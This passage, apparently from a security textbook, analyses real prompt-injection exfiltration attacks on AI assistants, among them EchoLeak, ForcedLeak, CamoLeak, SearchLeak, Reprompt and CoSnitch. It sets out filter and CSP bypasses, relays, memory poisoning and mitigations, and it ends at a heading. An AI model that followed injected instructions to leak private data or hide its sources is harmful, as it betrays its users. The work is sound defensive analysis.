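In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools, and published several example connectors that developers could use or copy. One let an assistant read and post messages in Slack. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* (2025) reports that Anthropic had not turned off link previews in this connector, so links posted through it triggered them.

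Rehberger demonstrated the flaw with two of Anthropic's products. In one demonstration, a developer asked the coding agent Claude Code to analyse a source file that contained instructions in invisible characters. The agent read an API key from a settings file on the developer's machine and posted a link containing it to Slack. Slack's preview service then sent the key to Rehberger's server. If the link led to an image, three Slack programs requested it, so the server received the key several times.

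In the other, a user asked the Claude desktop app to summarise a document and post the summary for the team. Instructions in the document made the assistant look up the latest message in a different channel, add it to a link and post the link in a private channel. The message still reached Rehberger's server.

Link previews make it risky to let an assistant post without approval, even if it can post only in one private channel, a restriction this connector allowed. Only the channel's members can read the message in Slack, but Slack's servers will still send the address of any link in it to the linked site, which can be anywhere on the internet.

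Rehberger reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later, though Rehberger could not tell whether the report was the reason. Anthropic no longer maintained the connector and planned no patch, but agreed to public disclosure. The connector still had more than 14,000 downloads a week, and Embrace The Red estimated from this that there were potentially tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. The estimate is loose because one developer or automated system can download the same package many times. The fix added two lines, the same two settings Rehberger had recommended the year before, and it stopped the previews in Rehberger's test.

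Ratings of the flaw's severity differed. NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a critical score of 9.3 out of 10 from the security company VulnCheck. NIST had not assessed the flaw itself. Rehberger gave it 7.5. In its score, VulnCheck assumed that an attacker could also tamper with or disable other systems, but its description mentions only data theft, so the lower score seems closer to what Rehberger demonstrated.

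VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* lists every default deployment as affected. Link previews are on in all of them, but a leak also requires the other two parts of the lethal trifecta, which are access to private data and exposure to untrusted content. Most assistants ask for approval before they use a tool, and a user who reads the request might spot a strange link. Rehberger expects many people to turn off these approval requests over time, which would make the attack zero-click.

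### Tests of agents in messaging apps in 2026

By early 2026 many people were talking to AI agents through the messaging apps they used with friends and colleagues. One popular agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run themselves and can connect to several of these apps. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw was exposed by default when used through Telegram. The agent's reply could contain a link with private data in its URL, and Telegram requested the link as soon as the reply arrived.

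PromptArmor also set up a public website where people could test other combinations of agent and app. The site records any preview request it receives and the data in the address. Visitors can then report which agent and app produced the request, or report that no request came. Wondrasek (2026), in *The Agentic Browser Attack Surface You Are Not Thinking About*, listed the results as they stood in February:

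| Messaging app | Agent | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio | At risk |
| Telegram | OpenClaw | At risk by default |
| Discord | OpenClaw | At risk |
| Slack | The bot of the coding tool Cursor | At risk |
| Slack | Anthropic's Claude app | Safer |
| WhatsApp | OpenClaw | Safer |
| Signal | OpenClaw, running in an isolated container | Safer |

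The Telegram and Teams results are the best supported because PromptArmor reports both directly. It says it demonstrated that Teams made insecure previews of links from Copilot Studio agents. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also names Teams with Copilot Studio, along with certain Slack bots. The other results come from reports by visitors, whose settings may not have been typical.

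Slack appears on both sides of the table, probably because Anthropic turned previews off for its Claude app and Cursor did not, although nobody in these sources confirms this. OpenClaw also appears on both sides, so neither the messaging app nor the agent alone determines the outcome. WhatsApp and Signal normally build previews on the sender's device, but an agent that sends messages through other software may skip that step.

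Teams with Copilot Studio accounted for the largest share of recorded previews, which Wondrasek attributes to how many companies use it. That share is a poor measure of risk because it depends on who chose to visit the test site. The tests also cover only the last step of an attack. A recorded preview means that private text in a link would leak, but not that the agent would follow an attacker's instruction to write the link. An update to either the agent or the app can change the outcome, so the "safer" results may no longer hold.

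OpenClaw's users can fix the Telegram problem themselves by changing one line in a configuration file. When PromptArmor did this and repeated the test, no data arrived. Users who don't know that previews are a risk are unlikely to make the change. PromptArmor wants messaging apps to offer preview controls to developers, and it wants agent developers to use them or pass the choice on to their users. It also suggests that apps allow different preview settings for each chat or channel. A company could then turn previews off wherever an agent posts and keep them in conversations between people, without relying on each agent's developer.

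## The 2025 zero-click flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

On 11 June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal company data by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to click anything. Microsoft's defences included a filter for outside links and a content security policy (CSP) for images, but Aim's research group, Aim Labs, got past all of them. The final step of the attack used the service that fetches link previews for Microsoft Teams.

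### Getting Copilot to retrieve the email

The attack could start only after Copilot retrieved the attacker's email. Copilot retrieves passages relevant to the user's question, so an email about parking permits would normally enter the context only when someone asked about parking.

Aim Labs' own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), explains how an attacker can make Copilot more likely to retrieve a malicious email. Microsoft doesn't publish how Copilot's retrieval works, so the report uses a simplified model. In this model, software turns each passage into a list of numbers, like a position on a map, and retrieves the passages nearest to the question. A short email has one position, but the software cuts a long email into pieces with their own positions, which gives it more chances to be near a question. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long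 email with sections on subjects that employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the malicious instructions in every section.

Ravia also describes a subtler method, in which an attacker alters some characters in a text to change its position on the map. A language model could presumably still read the altered text, so the attacker could scatter many such copies across the map. Aim Labs tested the effect of these changes using one of OpenAI's models to compute the positions. It measured closeness by cosine similarity, the usual measure, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between the altered text and the original fell as low as 0.7, less than that between two phrases about greeting cards and the philosophy of science. Aim Labs didn't know which model Copilot used to compute positions,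 so it kept to the simpler method, which worked.

The victim still had to use Copilot. According to Aim Labs, the email entered the context when the user asked a question, although Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* notes that the victim in Aim's demonstration video asked about a subject that the email mentioned. The attack still counts as zero-click because people normally use Copilot by asking it questions.

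### The classifier for injected prompts

Microsoft also calls indirect prompt injection a "cross-prompt injection attack", or XPIA. Copilot's XPIA classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, to keep them from reaching the model. Microsoft announced a similar classifier for outside developers in March 2024, as part of its Prompt Shields product (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*).

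Aim Labs worded its email in a way that got past the classifier. Ravia blames a shortage of good training examples, since real injections can be about almost any topic and use almost any phrasing, tone or language.

Microsoft (2025) describes Prompt Shields as a probabilistic defence, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but may not catch every one. Microsoft therefore tries to design its products so that an injection that gets through does no harm. In EchoLeak, preventing harm depended on the remaining defences.

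### The filter for outside links

Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral note, so Aim Labs first tried to get the data out through a link. To prevent this, Copilot had a filter that removed Markdown links to outside sites from an answer before the user could click them.

The filter recognised only one of the ways to write a link in Markdown. The common way, called inline, puts the address directly after the visible text:

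```
[delivery details](address)
```

The reference style puts a label there instead and gives the address on a separate line:

```
[delivery details][ref]

[ref]: address
```

The chat window turns inline and reference-style links into the same clickable link, but the filter removed only the inline version. It probably searched for text in square brackets followed by an address in round brackets, a pattern that reference-style links don't contain. Ravia found that shorter versions of the reference style, in which the visible text also serves as the label, got through too.

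The filter was what Microsoft calls a deterministic defence, which guarantees that a particular attack will fail. Microsoft prefers these to probabilistic defences where it can use them. But the guarantee extends only to what the rule covers, and this rule did not cover reference-style links. A safer design would have the software that displays the Markdown identify every link and then check each address, so that the filter and the chat window would use the same definition of a link.

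### An image in place of the click

At this point the attack required one click, and a user who found the link odd could ignore it. Aim Labs therefore replaced the link with an image, which the browser requests automatically, as in the 2023 attack on Bing Chat. Copilot's filter also removed outside images but, as with links, missed those written in the reference style.

The user had little chance of noticing. Reddy and Gujral suggest that the result would have looked like a broken image. Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have exposed the email, but the email's instructions also stopped Copilot from citing it.

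### How a Teams address got past the CSP

Copilot's content security policy let the browser load images only from approved domains. The allowlist, which Ravia reproduces, has 29 distinct entries, compared with the four that Rehberger saw in Bing Chat's policy in 2023. Eleven of the 29 start with a wildcard, which approves every address under a domain. The attacker's server was not on the list, so Aim Labs needed a relay, an approved service that would fetch an outside address itself.

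It found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company websites. An attacker could set up a SharePoint site and use a function that fetches outside pages to embed them. This got the data out, but the victim first had to sign in to SharePoint and accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

Aim Labs then found a relay that did not require an invitation, the service behind link previews in Teams. SC Media quotes a Microsoft employee saying on a developer forum that the service exists "to retrieve and cache external images". The service's address was under a Teams domain that the CSP allowed with a wildcard.

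Suppose Maria's company had used Copilot in early 2025. The image's address would start with the Teams server and contain a second address, on the stranger's server, with the salaries at the end. Maria's browser would request the image because it came from an approved domain. The Teams server would then fetch the second address, sending the salaries to the stranger. Nobody would need to post a message in Teams, because the browser would call the preview service directly.

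Secondary accounts differ on this step. Willison (2025) calls the Teams address an open redirect, which sends the browser on to any other site. But Ravia explains that the browser would not follow a redirect here, so Aim Labs needed a server that made the request itself. Reddy and Gujral suggest that the attacker might see a request from the victim's own IP address, but this is unlikely because the CSP would have blocked a direct request. The company's firewall would probably have logged only a connection to Teams.

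### LLM scope violation

Aim Labs coined the term "LLM scope violation" for the attack's central step, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a large language model (LLM) use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an outsider's email made Copilot pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address, so the attacker didn't need to know what was there. The data at risk included the chat history, any files or messages Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's name.

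Copilot was allowed to read everything it leaked, so it is misleading to explain the term, as Goldman does, as a model accessing or exposing data beyond what it is authorised to handle. Ravia's comparison with older software fits better because it describes a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own authority.

Ravia argues that naming a specific kind of flaw can lead to a specific defence. "Buffer overflow" covers many kinds of memory error, and Ravia thinks naming one of them, the stack overflow, was important for developing a protection against it. Willison doubts that scope violation is a new pattern or needs its own term, because language models have never been able to take account of where text came from.

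Willison is right about the cause, but "scope violation" describes something narrower than prompt injection. An email that only makes a summary false is a prompt injection that doesn't misuse private data. In principle, a defender could look for outside text that affects how the assistant uses internal data. However, users often want the assistant to combine the two, for example when they ask Copilot to compare a supplier's offer with the budget. Aim also had a commercial interest in the term, because it had developed protections against scope violations.

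### Whether EchoLeak was the first

Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* repeated the claim. Later in its report, Aim Labs makes a narrower claim, that EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack on a widely used product to need no specific user behaviour and place no restriction on what data an attacker could take. It says that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot to a malicious resource or put strong limits on the data.

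The broad claim is wrong, because the Bing Chat attack of 2023 leaked data without a click. An attack on Google Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, did the same that year and also got past CSP. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Rehberger put instructions in a Google Doc that made Bard display an image whose address contained words from the conversation. Google's CSP blocked images from outside servers but allowed Google's own domains. Google lets people run small programs on those domains, so Rehberger wrote one that saved whatever it received. He reported the attack on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a fix a month later. The CSP had not changed, so Rehberger guessed that Google had added a filter.

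Microsoft 365 Copilot had leaked data before. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack in which a malicious email made Copilot search for other emails, such as one with a login code, and put their contents in a link as invisible characters. The victim had to click the link. Rehberger demonstrated the full attack to Microsoft in February 2024. By July it no longer worked, and Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links. That August, Michael Bargury presented another attack on Copilot at the DEF CON hacking conference, which began when the user asked for a summary of an email with hidden text (Willison, 2024, *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*).

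The earlier cases compare with EchoLeak as follows:

| Attack | How the attacker's text reached the assistant | Click needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | The user had the web page open | No |
| Google Bard, 2023 | The user brought the document into the chat | No |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, early 2024 | The user asked about the email or document | Yes |
| Slack AI, August 2024 | Retrieval found the message | Yes |
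| EchoLeak, 2025 | Retrieval found the email | No |

Aim Labs' narrower claim is consistent with these cases. Every part of EchoLeak had a precedent, but none of the earlier attacks combined text that the assistant retrieved on its own with a way to send data out without a click. This combination matters because the attacker only has to send an email and wait. The early 2024 attack went further in one respect, by making Copilot search for more private data, whereas Aim Labs described the theft of data already in the context.

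Demonstrations of such attacks before EchoLeak also worked on products that the public was using, and EchoLeak, like them, has no confirmed victims. Reddy and Gujral therefore exaggerate when they write that people largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak, with no confirmed breaches.

### From the report to the fix

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft first attempted a fix in April but found further security issues around the flaw in May. Microsoft finished the fix that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until 11 June to publish its findings.

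According to Gruss, Microsoft took five months in total to fix the flaw, which was "on the (very) high side". Gruss said this was partly because the flaw was so new that Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain it to them. That explanation is only partly convincing, because Microsoft had dealt with Rehberger's attack on the same product a year earlier.

Microsoft published an entry for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST. Both scores are based on an easy attack that needs no account or user action and causes a high loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also counted some potential for tampering and assumed that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component. The assumption about spread is reasonable, since a flaw in Copilot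 exposed mail and files held by other services. Aim Labs' report gives less support to the potential for tampering, because it demonstrates only theft.

Nobody has reported an attacker using EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, marks the flaw as not exploited. On 14 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Microsoft could check more easily than most vendors because data stolen through the Teams relay would have passed through its servers. But Microsoft didn't explain in its statement or advisory what it looked for.

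The advisory calls the flaw "fully mitigated" without describing the change. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes reference-style links and images from incoming external content, but they cite no source. That change alone would not be enough, since the model can write a reference-style link even if the email doesn't contain one. Neither the advisory nor Aim Labs' report says whether Microsoft closed the Teams relay.

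### Which proposed mitigations would have stopped it

Reddy and Gujral propose several mitigations and chart which steps of the attack each would block. They refer to results "in our tests" but also state that they ran no experiments, so the chart is best read as informed opinion.

One proposal was to have Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside content only when the user asked for it, which would have kept the email out of the context. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", although their chart shows this measure failing to stop zero-click theft. Their claim holds for questions on internal subjects such as onboarding, but the measure would not protect a user who asked for a summary of recent mail, including mail from strangers.

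Aim Security's *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability*, a Q&A page, says that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If that setting worked as described, it would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also have made Copilot much less useful for handling mail. Aim Labs, however, reported that it knew of no administrator's setting that could have prevented the attack.

Reddy and Gujral also suggest tagging outside text so that the model treats it as untrusted. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, surrounds outside text with random markers, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes it. Tagging might have stopped the model from following the email's instructions, but Microsoft classes Spotlighting as probabilistic, and the *ASIDE* results also suggest that tagging would not have been reliable.

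Another suggestion is to remove untrusted web addresses from incoming text, so that the model never receives an address to send the data to. That would have stopped Aim Labs' email as written. But in 2023 Rehberger's instructions had Bing Chat assemble the image piece by piece, and an attacker could try the same with an address.

Checking the model's answer before display would have blocked both the link and the image if the check covered every way of writing them. A check that only compared domains with an allowlist could still have passed the final image, because its address belonged to Teams. Reddy and Gujral credit URL allowlists in their chart with stopping the theft, but an allowlist would do so only if it left out the relay. Checkmarx quotes Google as saying that its block on external images makes EchoLeak "not applicable to Gemini". That protection depends on which addresses Google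 treats as external, since Rehberger's program for the Bard attack ran on Google's own domains.

A stricter CSP has the same limitation. Reddy and Gujral recommend approving only the vendor-owned domains that the app needs, without wildcards. Removing the Teams wildcard would have blocked the Teams relay. However, if Copilot had needed images from the same Teams server, a policy that approved the whole server would still have allowed the relay.

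The image let EchoLeak work without a click, but the attack would have needed one if Copilot had asked the user before contacting an outside site. Microsoft already requires the user's approval in Outlook, where Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it. To stop EchoLeak, the request would have had to show the attacker's address, because a user who saw only the name of a Teams server would probably have agreed.

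Monitoring outgoing data for personal details or suspicious addresses would have been a weaker defence, and Reddy and Gujral's chart shows it failing. A monitor could easily miss a login code because it can look like an ordinary number in an address.

The proposal that best fits the Teams relay is a signed media proxy, a service that fetches an image only if its address includes a valid signature, which the vendor's software computes from the address with a secret key. If the Teams preview service had required a signature, it would have refused the request, because neither the attacker nor the model could have produced one. This works only if the vendor's software doesn't sign addresses written by the model.

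## Trusted services that pass data on

The Teams relay in EchoLeak exploited a weakness that every allowlist shares. An allowlist restricts which server receives the data first, but not where that server sends it or who can read it there.

### What an allowlist leaves open

Maria's browser checks only its own requests against the list. If an approved server forwards the salaries in a separate request, that request doesn't pass through her browser or her company's firewall.

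Vendors usually approve a domain because they own it or know who does. That is good evidence that the owner won't steal the salaries, but much weaker evidence that no service on the domain will pass them on to someone else. A large company may run hundreds of services under one domain, and a wildcard entry approves them all, including any that the company adds later.

Attackers can get data out through four kinds of approved address:

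- open fetchers, which request any address that a visitor supplies, as link-preview services and image searches do;
- image proxies, which fetch outside pictures for a website so that visitors' browsers don't have to contact other servers;
- hosting domains, where anyone can publish a page, a form or a small program;
- expired domains, which are still on the list although the owner has stopped paying for them, so that anyone can register them and receive whatever browsers send there.

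Open fetchers and image proxies are relays in the strict sense, since they forward data to another server. An attacker can collect data directly at a hosting domain or an expired domain, so neither has to forward anything.

### Bard and other cases of hosting on Google's domains

Rehberger attacked Google Bard in 2023, soon after Bard gained access to its users' Gmail and documents. He collected the data with a program running on Google Apps Script, a tool for writing small programs that automate documents. Apps Script gives each program a web address on Google's own domains, which Bard's content security policy (CSP) allowed.

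Rehberger's program wrote whatever it received into a Google Doc. Google seemed at first to require visitors to sign in, but Embrace The Red describes a setting that removed the requirement. In the demonstration, the first 20 words of the user's conversation appeared in Rehberger's document. Lampson would have called this a storage channel. The data never had to leave Google's servers, because the attacker could read it in the document.

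Google also treated its own domains as safe in Google Colab, a site for writing and running code. Colab shows a confirmation page before opening a link to another website, but Embrace The Red found that links to Google's domains skipped this page, even when they led to an Apps Script program. A user who clicked such a link would have sent the data in it to a stranger without seeing a warning.

Other companies also approve Google's domains. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on Superhuman, an email app whose CSP allowed images from the domain that hosts Google Docs. Google Forms runs on that domain too, and a form can save answers included in its web address. An injected instruction could therefore make the app add private details from the user's inbox to the address of an attacker's form and load that address as an image, and the form would save the details. Superhuman treated the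 report as urgent and issued a fix. Google controlled what ran on the domain, so Superhuman could change only its own policy.

### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

In 2025 the security company Noma found that the CSP for Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, still approved a domain that had expired. The domain was on sale for as little as $5 (The Hacker News, 2025), and the researchers registered it themselves (Willison, 2025). Its name contained "salesforce", so anyone reading the list of approved domains could easily have thought Salesforce still owned it.

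Noma called its attack ForcedLeak. Many companies that use Salesforce have a website form that saves potential customers' details in a sales database as a new "lead". Noma put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the lead, the agent followed those instructions as well as the employee's. It looked up the email addresses of the company's leads and put them in the address of an image on the expired domain. The attacker needed only the public form and did not need an account or an employee's email address.

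Salesforce Ben quotes Noma saying that the theft "would have been impossible" without a way past the CSP. That is true if the data leaves through an image, but not if it leaves through a link that the employee clicks.

Ravia, whose team found EchoLeak, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of the same attack. The two share most of their steps: a stranger's text enters the context during ordinary work, and an image carries the data to an approved domain. Noma's final step was simpler because it owned the approved domain and didn't need a service like the Teams preview to forward the data.

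Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later, according to the timeline in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce took back the domain and, on 8 September, began checking the addresses in its agents' output against a list of trusted ones. Unlike the CSP, this check should cover links as well as images. But another lapsed domain on the list would cause the same problem. A company can prevent that fairly easily by regularly checking who owns each domain on its list.

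### CamoLeak and the signed image proxy

GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, already required signed addresses for outside images in 2025. This requirement would have stopped the Teams relay, but Legit Security still got private data out of GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant.

GitHub's CSP blocks images from domains that GitHub doesn't own. So that people can still use outside pictures in their project pages, GitHub runs an image proxy called Camo, which works as follows:

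1. Someone saves a page that contains the address of an outside picture.
2. GitHub replaces it with an address on Camo. The new address includes a signature that only GitHub can compute.
3. A reader's browser requests the Camo address.
4. Camo checks the signature. If it is valid, Camo fetches the picture and passes it on.

If a model added private text to the outside address, the signature would no longer match and Camo would refuse the request.

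Legit Security's researcher instead made one image address for each letter and symbol in advance and had GitHub sign them all, using a public service that converts Markdown. The injected instructions included all the signed addresses. Copilot Chat could then spell out private text by displaying the matching images in order, and the researcher could read the text from the sequence of requests to their server. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the victim saw nothing. Camo might have served the images for repeated letters from a stored copy without contacting the server again, but the researcher found a way around this.

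This is a practical use of the small leak that images with fixed addresses allow. Each request conveys one character, so a 40-character key takes 40 images. If the model could write addresses freely, it could fit the whole key in one. The signature therefore made the channel much slower but didn't close it.

The slower channel could still carry valuable data. In one demonstration, Legit Security took the description of an unfixed security flaw from a private project. In another, Copilot Chat searched the victim's code for an access key to Amazon's cloud service and leaked the result. The instructions to Copilot Chat were in a comment on a proposed code change, and GitHub lets authors hide such comments from readers. The project's owner got the usual notification of the proposal, but it didn't include the hidden text. Anyone who then asked Copilot Chat about the proposal could trigger the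 attack, and the assistant had access to all of that person's private projects.

By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed the flaw by turning off images in Copilot Chat. Camo could perhaps have stayed in use if it had downloaded each image when it signed the address and served only its own copy from then on. The attacker's server would then have received no requests when the victim's browser loaded the images. Legit Security also got Copilot Chat to put private code in an ordinary link, which leaked the code if the user clicked it, and turning off images would not have prevented that.

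News of the attack appeared on 8 October 2025. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, states that the flaw "directly led to harm" by leaking private code. Legit Security describes only its own demonstrations, so "could have led to harm" would be more accurate.

### SearchLeak

On 15 June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack in which Bing's image search carried data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Taler, the researcher who found it, attacked Copilot Enterprise Search, the part of the product that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The victim had to click one link.

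#### A search that Copilot treated as an instruction

Search sites often put the user's query in the web address so that people can save or share a search. Copilot Search did this too, but Copilot followed any instructions in the query. An attacker could write a link with instructions for Copilot to find an email and put its title in the address of an image. As soon as the page opened, Copilot carried out the instructions using the victim's access to company data. Varonis calls this technique parameter-to-prompt injection.

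EchoLeak worked only if Copilot retrieved the attacker's email, whereas in SearchLeak the attacker's text took the place of the user's own request. Defences that mark retrieved text as untrusted, such as Microsoft's Spotlighting, would so presumably have had nothing to mark. The attacker could also choose what Copilot looked for.

The need for a click was probably a small limitation, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address. Phishing filters were unlikely to block it, and an employee who checked the domain would have found nothing wrong.

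#### A safeguard that acted too late

Microsoft had a safeguard against images in Copilot's answers. It wrapped the answer in HTML's markup for computer code, which makes a browser show an image tag as text instead of loading the image. But Copilot, like most assistants, streams its answers, which means that it sends them to the browser piece by piece while the model is still writing. The order of events was:

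1. Copilot starts to stream the answer.
2. The image tag arrives, and the browser requests the image at once.
3. Copilot finishes the answer.
4. The safeguard wraps the answer, and the image tag turns into harmless text.

If the answer took six seconds to stream and the tag arrived after two, the safeguard would be about four seconds late. This is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of two events happens first. Attackers often need many attempts to win such a race, but here the tag always arrived before the answer was complete, so the request should have gone out before the safeguard acted almost every time.

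The filter in EchoLeak failed because it didn't cover one way of writing links and images. The safeguard in SearchLeak did cover the image tag, and failed only because it ran after the browser had acted on the tag. Taler recommends making each piece of an answer safe before the browser displays it. This is harder to build than a check on the finished text, because a tag can be split across two pieces, but a later check can't undo a request the browser has already sent.

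#### Bing as the relay

The page's CSP would have blocked an image from the attacker's server, but it allowed every address under Bing's domain. Users can search Bing with a picture by giving its web address, and Bing's servers then fetch the picture to analyse it.

The image tag in Copilot's answer therefore contained a Bing URL. That URL contained a second one, which pointed to the attacker's server and included the email's title. When the browser contacted Bing, Bing requested the second URL, and the title appeared in the attacker's log.

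Security engineers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF), a flaw that lets an outsider choose which addresses a server contacts. Attackers traditionally use SSRF to reach machines inside a company's network that they can't contact directly. In SearchLeak, Bing contacted a machine the attacker already controlled, and the attacker wanted only the address Bing requested.

An image search has to fetch pictures, so Bing may not have had a fault to fix. The danger came from approving Bing on a page that displayed text written by a model with access to private data. Taler advises companies to treat any approved domain that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route for leaking data.

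#### Severity and the fix

Varonis demonstrated the theft of an email's title, giving the example of one that contained a security code. The Hacker News points out that such codes often stay valid for a few minutes, so a script that reads the attacker's log could use one in time to take over an account. Taler also lists the text of emails, calendar entries and company files as at risk. That seems right, since Copilot Search could read all of them and the rest of the attack would work the same way.

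Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, as critical but gave it a severity score of 6.5 out of 10. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, on the assumption that the victim didn't have to do anything. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes this and says the database also gives 6.5. The database may have corrected its entry between the two reports. The attack needed a click, so 6.5 is the correct score under the scoring rules.

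Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers, and The Next Web reports that the company found no evidence of malicious use. Removing any one of the three weaknesses would have stopped the attack, but Taler doesn't specify which Microsoft removed. One of the ReLeak attacks that Simonovich disclosed in December 2026 also sent data out through Bing, so the June fix may have left that relay open.

### Reprompt and CoSnitch

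Taler had already used a prompt in a link to attack Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes how one click on a Microsoft link made Copilot run the attacker's prompt in the victim's signed-in session. The prompt made Copilot open a web address on the attacker's server that contained private data. Copilot could open web pages itself, so the attack needed no relay. Varonis credits earlier research on putting prompts in links by the security companies Tenable, on ChatGPT, and LayerX, on the AI search engine Perplexity.

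Copilot had a safeguard that could remove sensitive data from an address before opening it, but Varonis found that the safeguard applied only to the first request. After that, the attacker's server could answer each request with a new instruction. In the demonstration, the server requested the user's name, the time, the user's location and a summary of the last conversation, in that order. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what the attacker would take, and the theft continued even if the victim closed the tab. Varonis claims that there was no limit to the amount or type of data, though the attacker could take only what Copilot Personal had access to. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies, was not affected.

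The Reprompt attack was public by 14 January 2026, when Underhill (2026) called it newly disclosed in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*. The Cloud Security Alliance's copy of Taler's *Reprompt* (2026) is dated 30 March, and Varonis' own page shows an update in June, but neither can be the date of first publication. The Next Web reports that Microsoft learned of the flaw in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026.

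EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak were disclosed over a year, from June 2025 to June 2026, though The Next Web counts them as three disclosures in six months. It also says each got past protections that the previous fix should have provided, but Reprompt affected a different product from the other two and didn't depend on EchoLeak's filter or relay. The claim is fairer for SearchLeak, because Microsoft patched Reprompt in one product in January, and Varonis disclosed in June that a prompt in a link had still worked in another.

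On 18 August 2026, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, another attack on Copilot Personal. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a prompt in a link would normally only appear in the input box, and the user had to press Enter to run it. A second, undocumented setting in the link made Copilot run the prompt immediately. Varonis' earlier *Reprompt* says that a prompt in a link ran without any such setting. Microsoft may have changed this between the two accounts, though neither mentions a change.

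Varonis learned of the setting from Copilot. Its researchers kept asking why a link could not run a prompt automatically, and Copilot's explanations included a list of settings that Microsoft had supposedly disabled, one of which still worked. A chatbot's account of its own software is often unreliable, but the researchers could check this one by building the link.

Once the prompt was running, it could make Copilot search any apps the user had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. It then opened a page on the attacker's server with the results encoded in the page's URL, as in Reprompt. A work mailbox was therefore also at risk if its owner had connected it, even though the product was meant for consumers.

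CoSnitch also included an attack on Copilot's memory, where the assistant keeps notes about a user between conversations. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, hidden text on the page could add an instruction to the memory. Changing a password would not remove it. Users can delete it in Copilot's settings if they know to look, although Varonis at one point describes it as "persisting forever". Varonis used this attack to make Copilot play down a security flaw, and suggests that a stored instruction could also make Copilot leak its later answers by forwarding them.

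Microsoft received the report in December 2025 and took about eight months to fix the flaw, CVE-2026-24301. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives a severity score of 8.8 and speculates that Microsoft told Copilot to stop explaining its safeguards. That alone would have been a poor fix, since anyone who already knew the setting could have kept using it. To stop the one-click attack, Microsoft had to make Copilot wait for the user to press Enter. Even then, a user could press Enter without reading a long prompt on a genuine Microsoft page.

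## Web requests the assistant makes itself

Many assistants can now open web pages and run searches, and a tool that does either can also send data out. In Reprompt and CoSnitch, Copilot Personal leaked data by opening a page on the attacker's server.

### How a browsing tool sends data

Suppose Maria's company has turned off images, links and link previews in her assistant, but the assistant can still look things up on the web. The stranger's delivery notice contains instructions to check the parcel on a tracking page and to include the staff salaries in the page's address. The model puts this address in a tool call (a written request to use a tool), and the provider's software opens the page. As with an image, the salaries reach the stranger's server as part of the address.

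When the assistant opens a web page, the server's reply enters the model's context, whereas the reply to an image request reaches only the browser. The attacker can therefore use the page to send further instructions, as Varonis did in Reprompt. The assistant can then open one page after another, so the length limit on a single address matters less.

A search tool sends a query to a search company instead of requesting a specific web address. The company isn't entitled to Maria's payroll either, but the stranger normally can't read other people's searches. A tool that opens pages is therefore much more useful to an attacker. The two tools are often separate, so one can be removed without the other.

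### Where the request comes from

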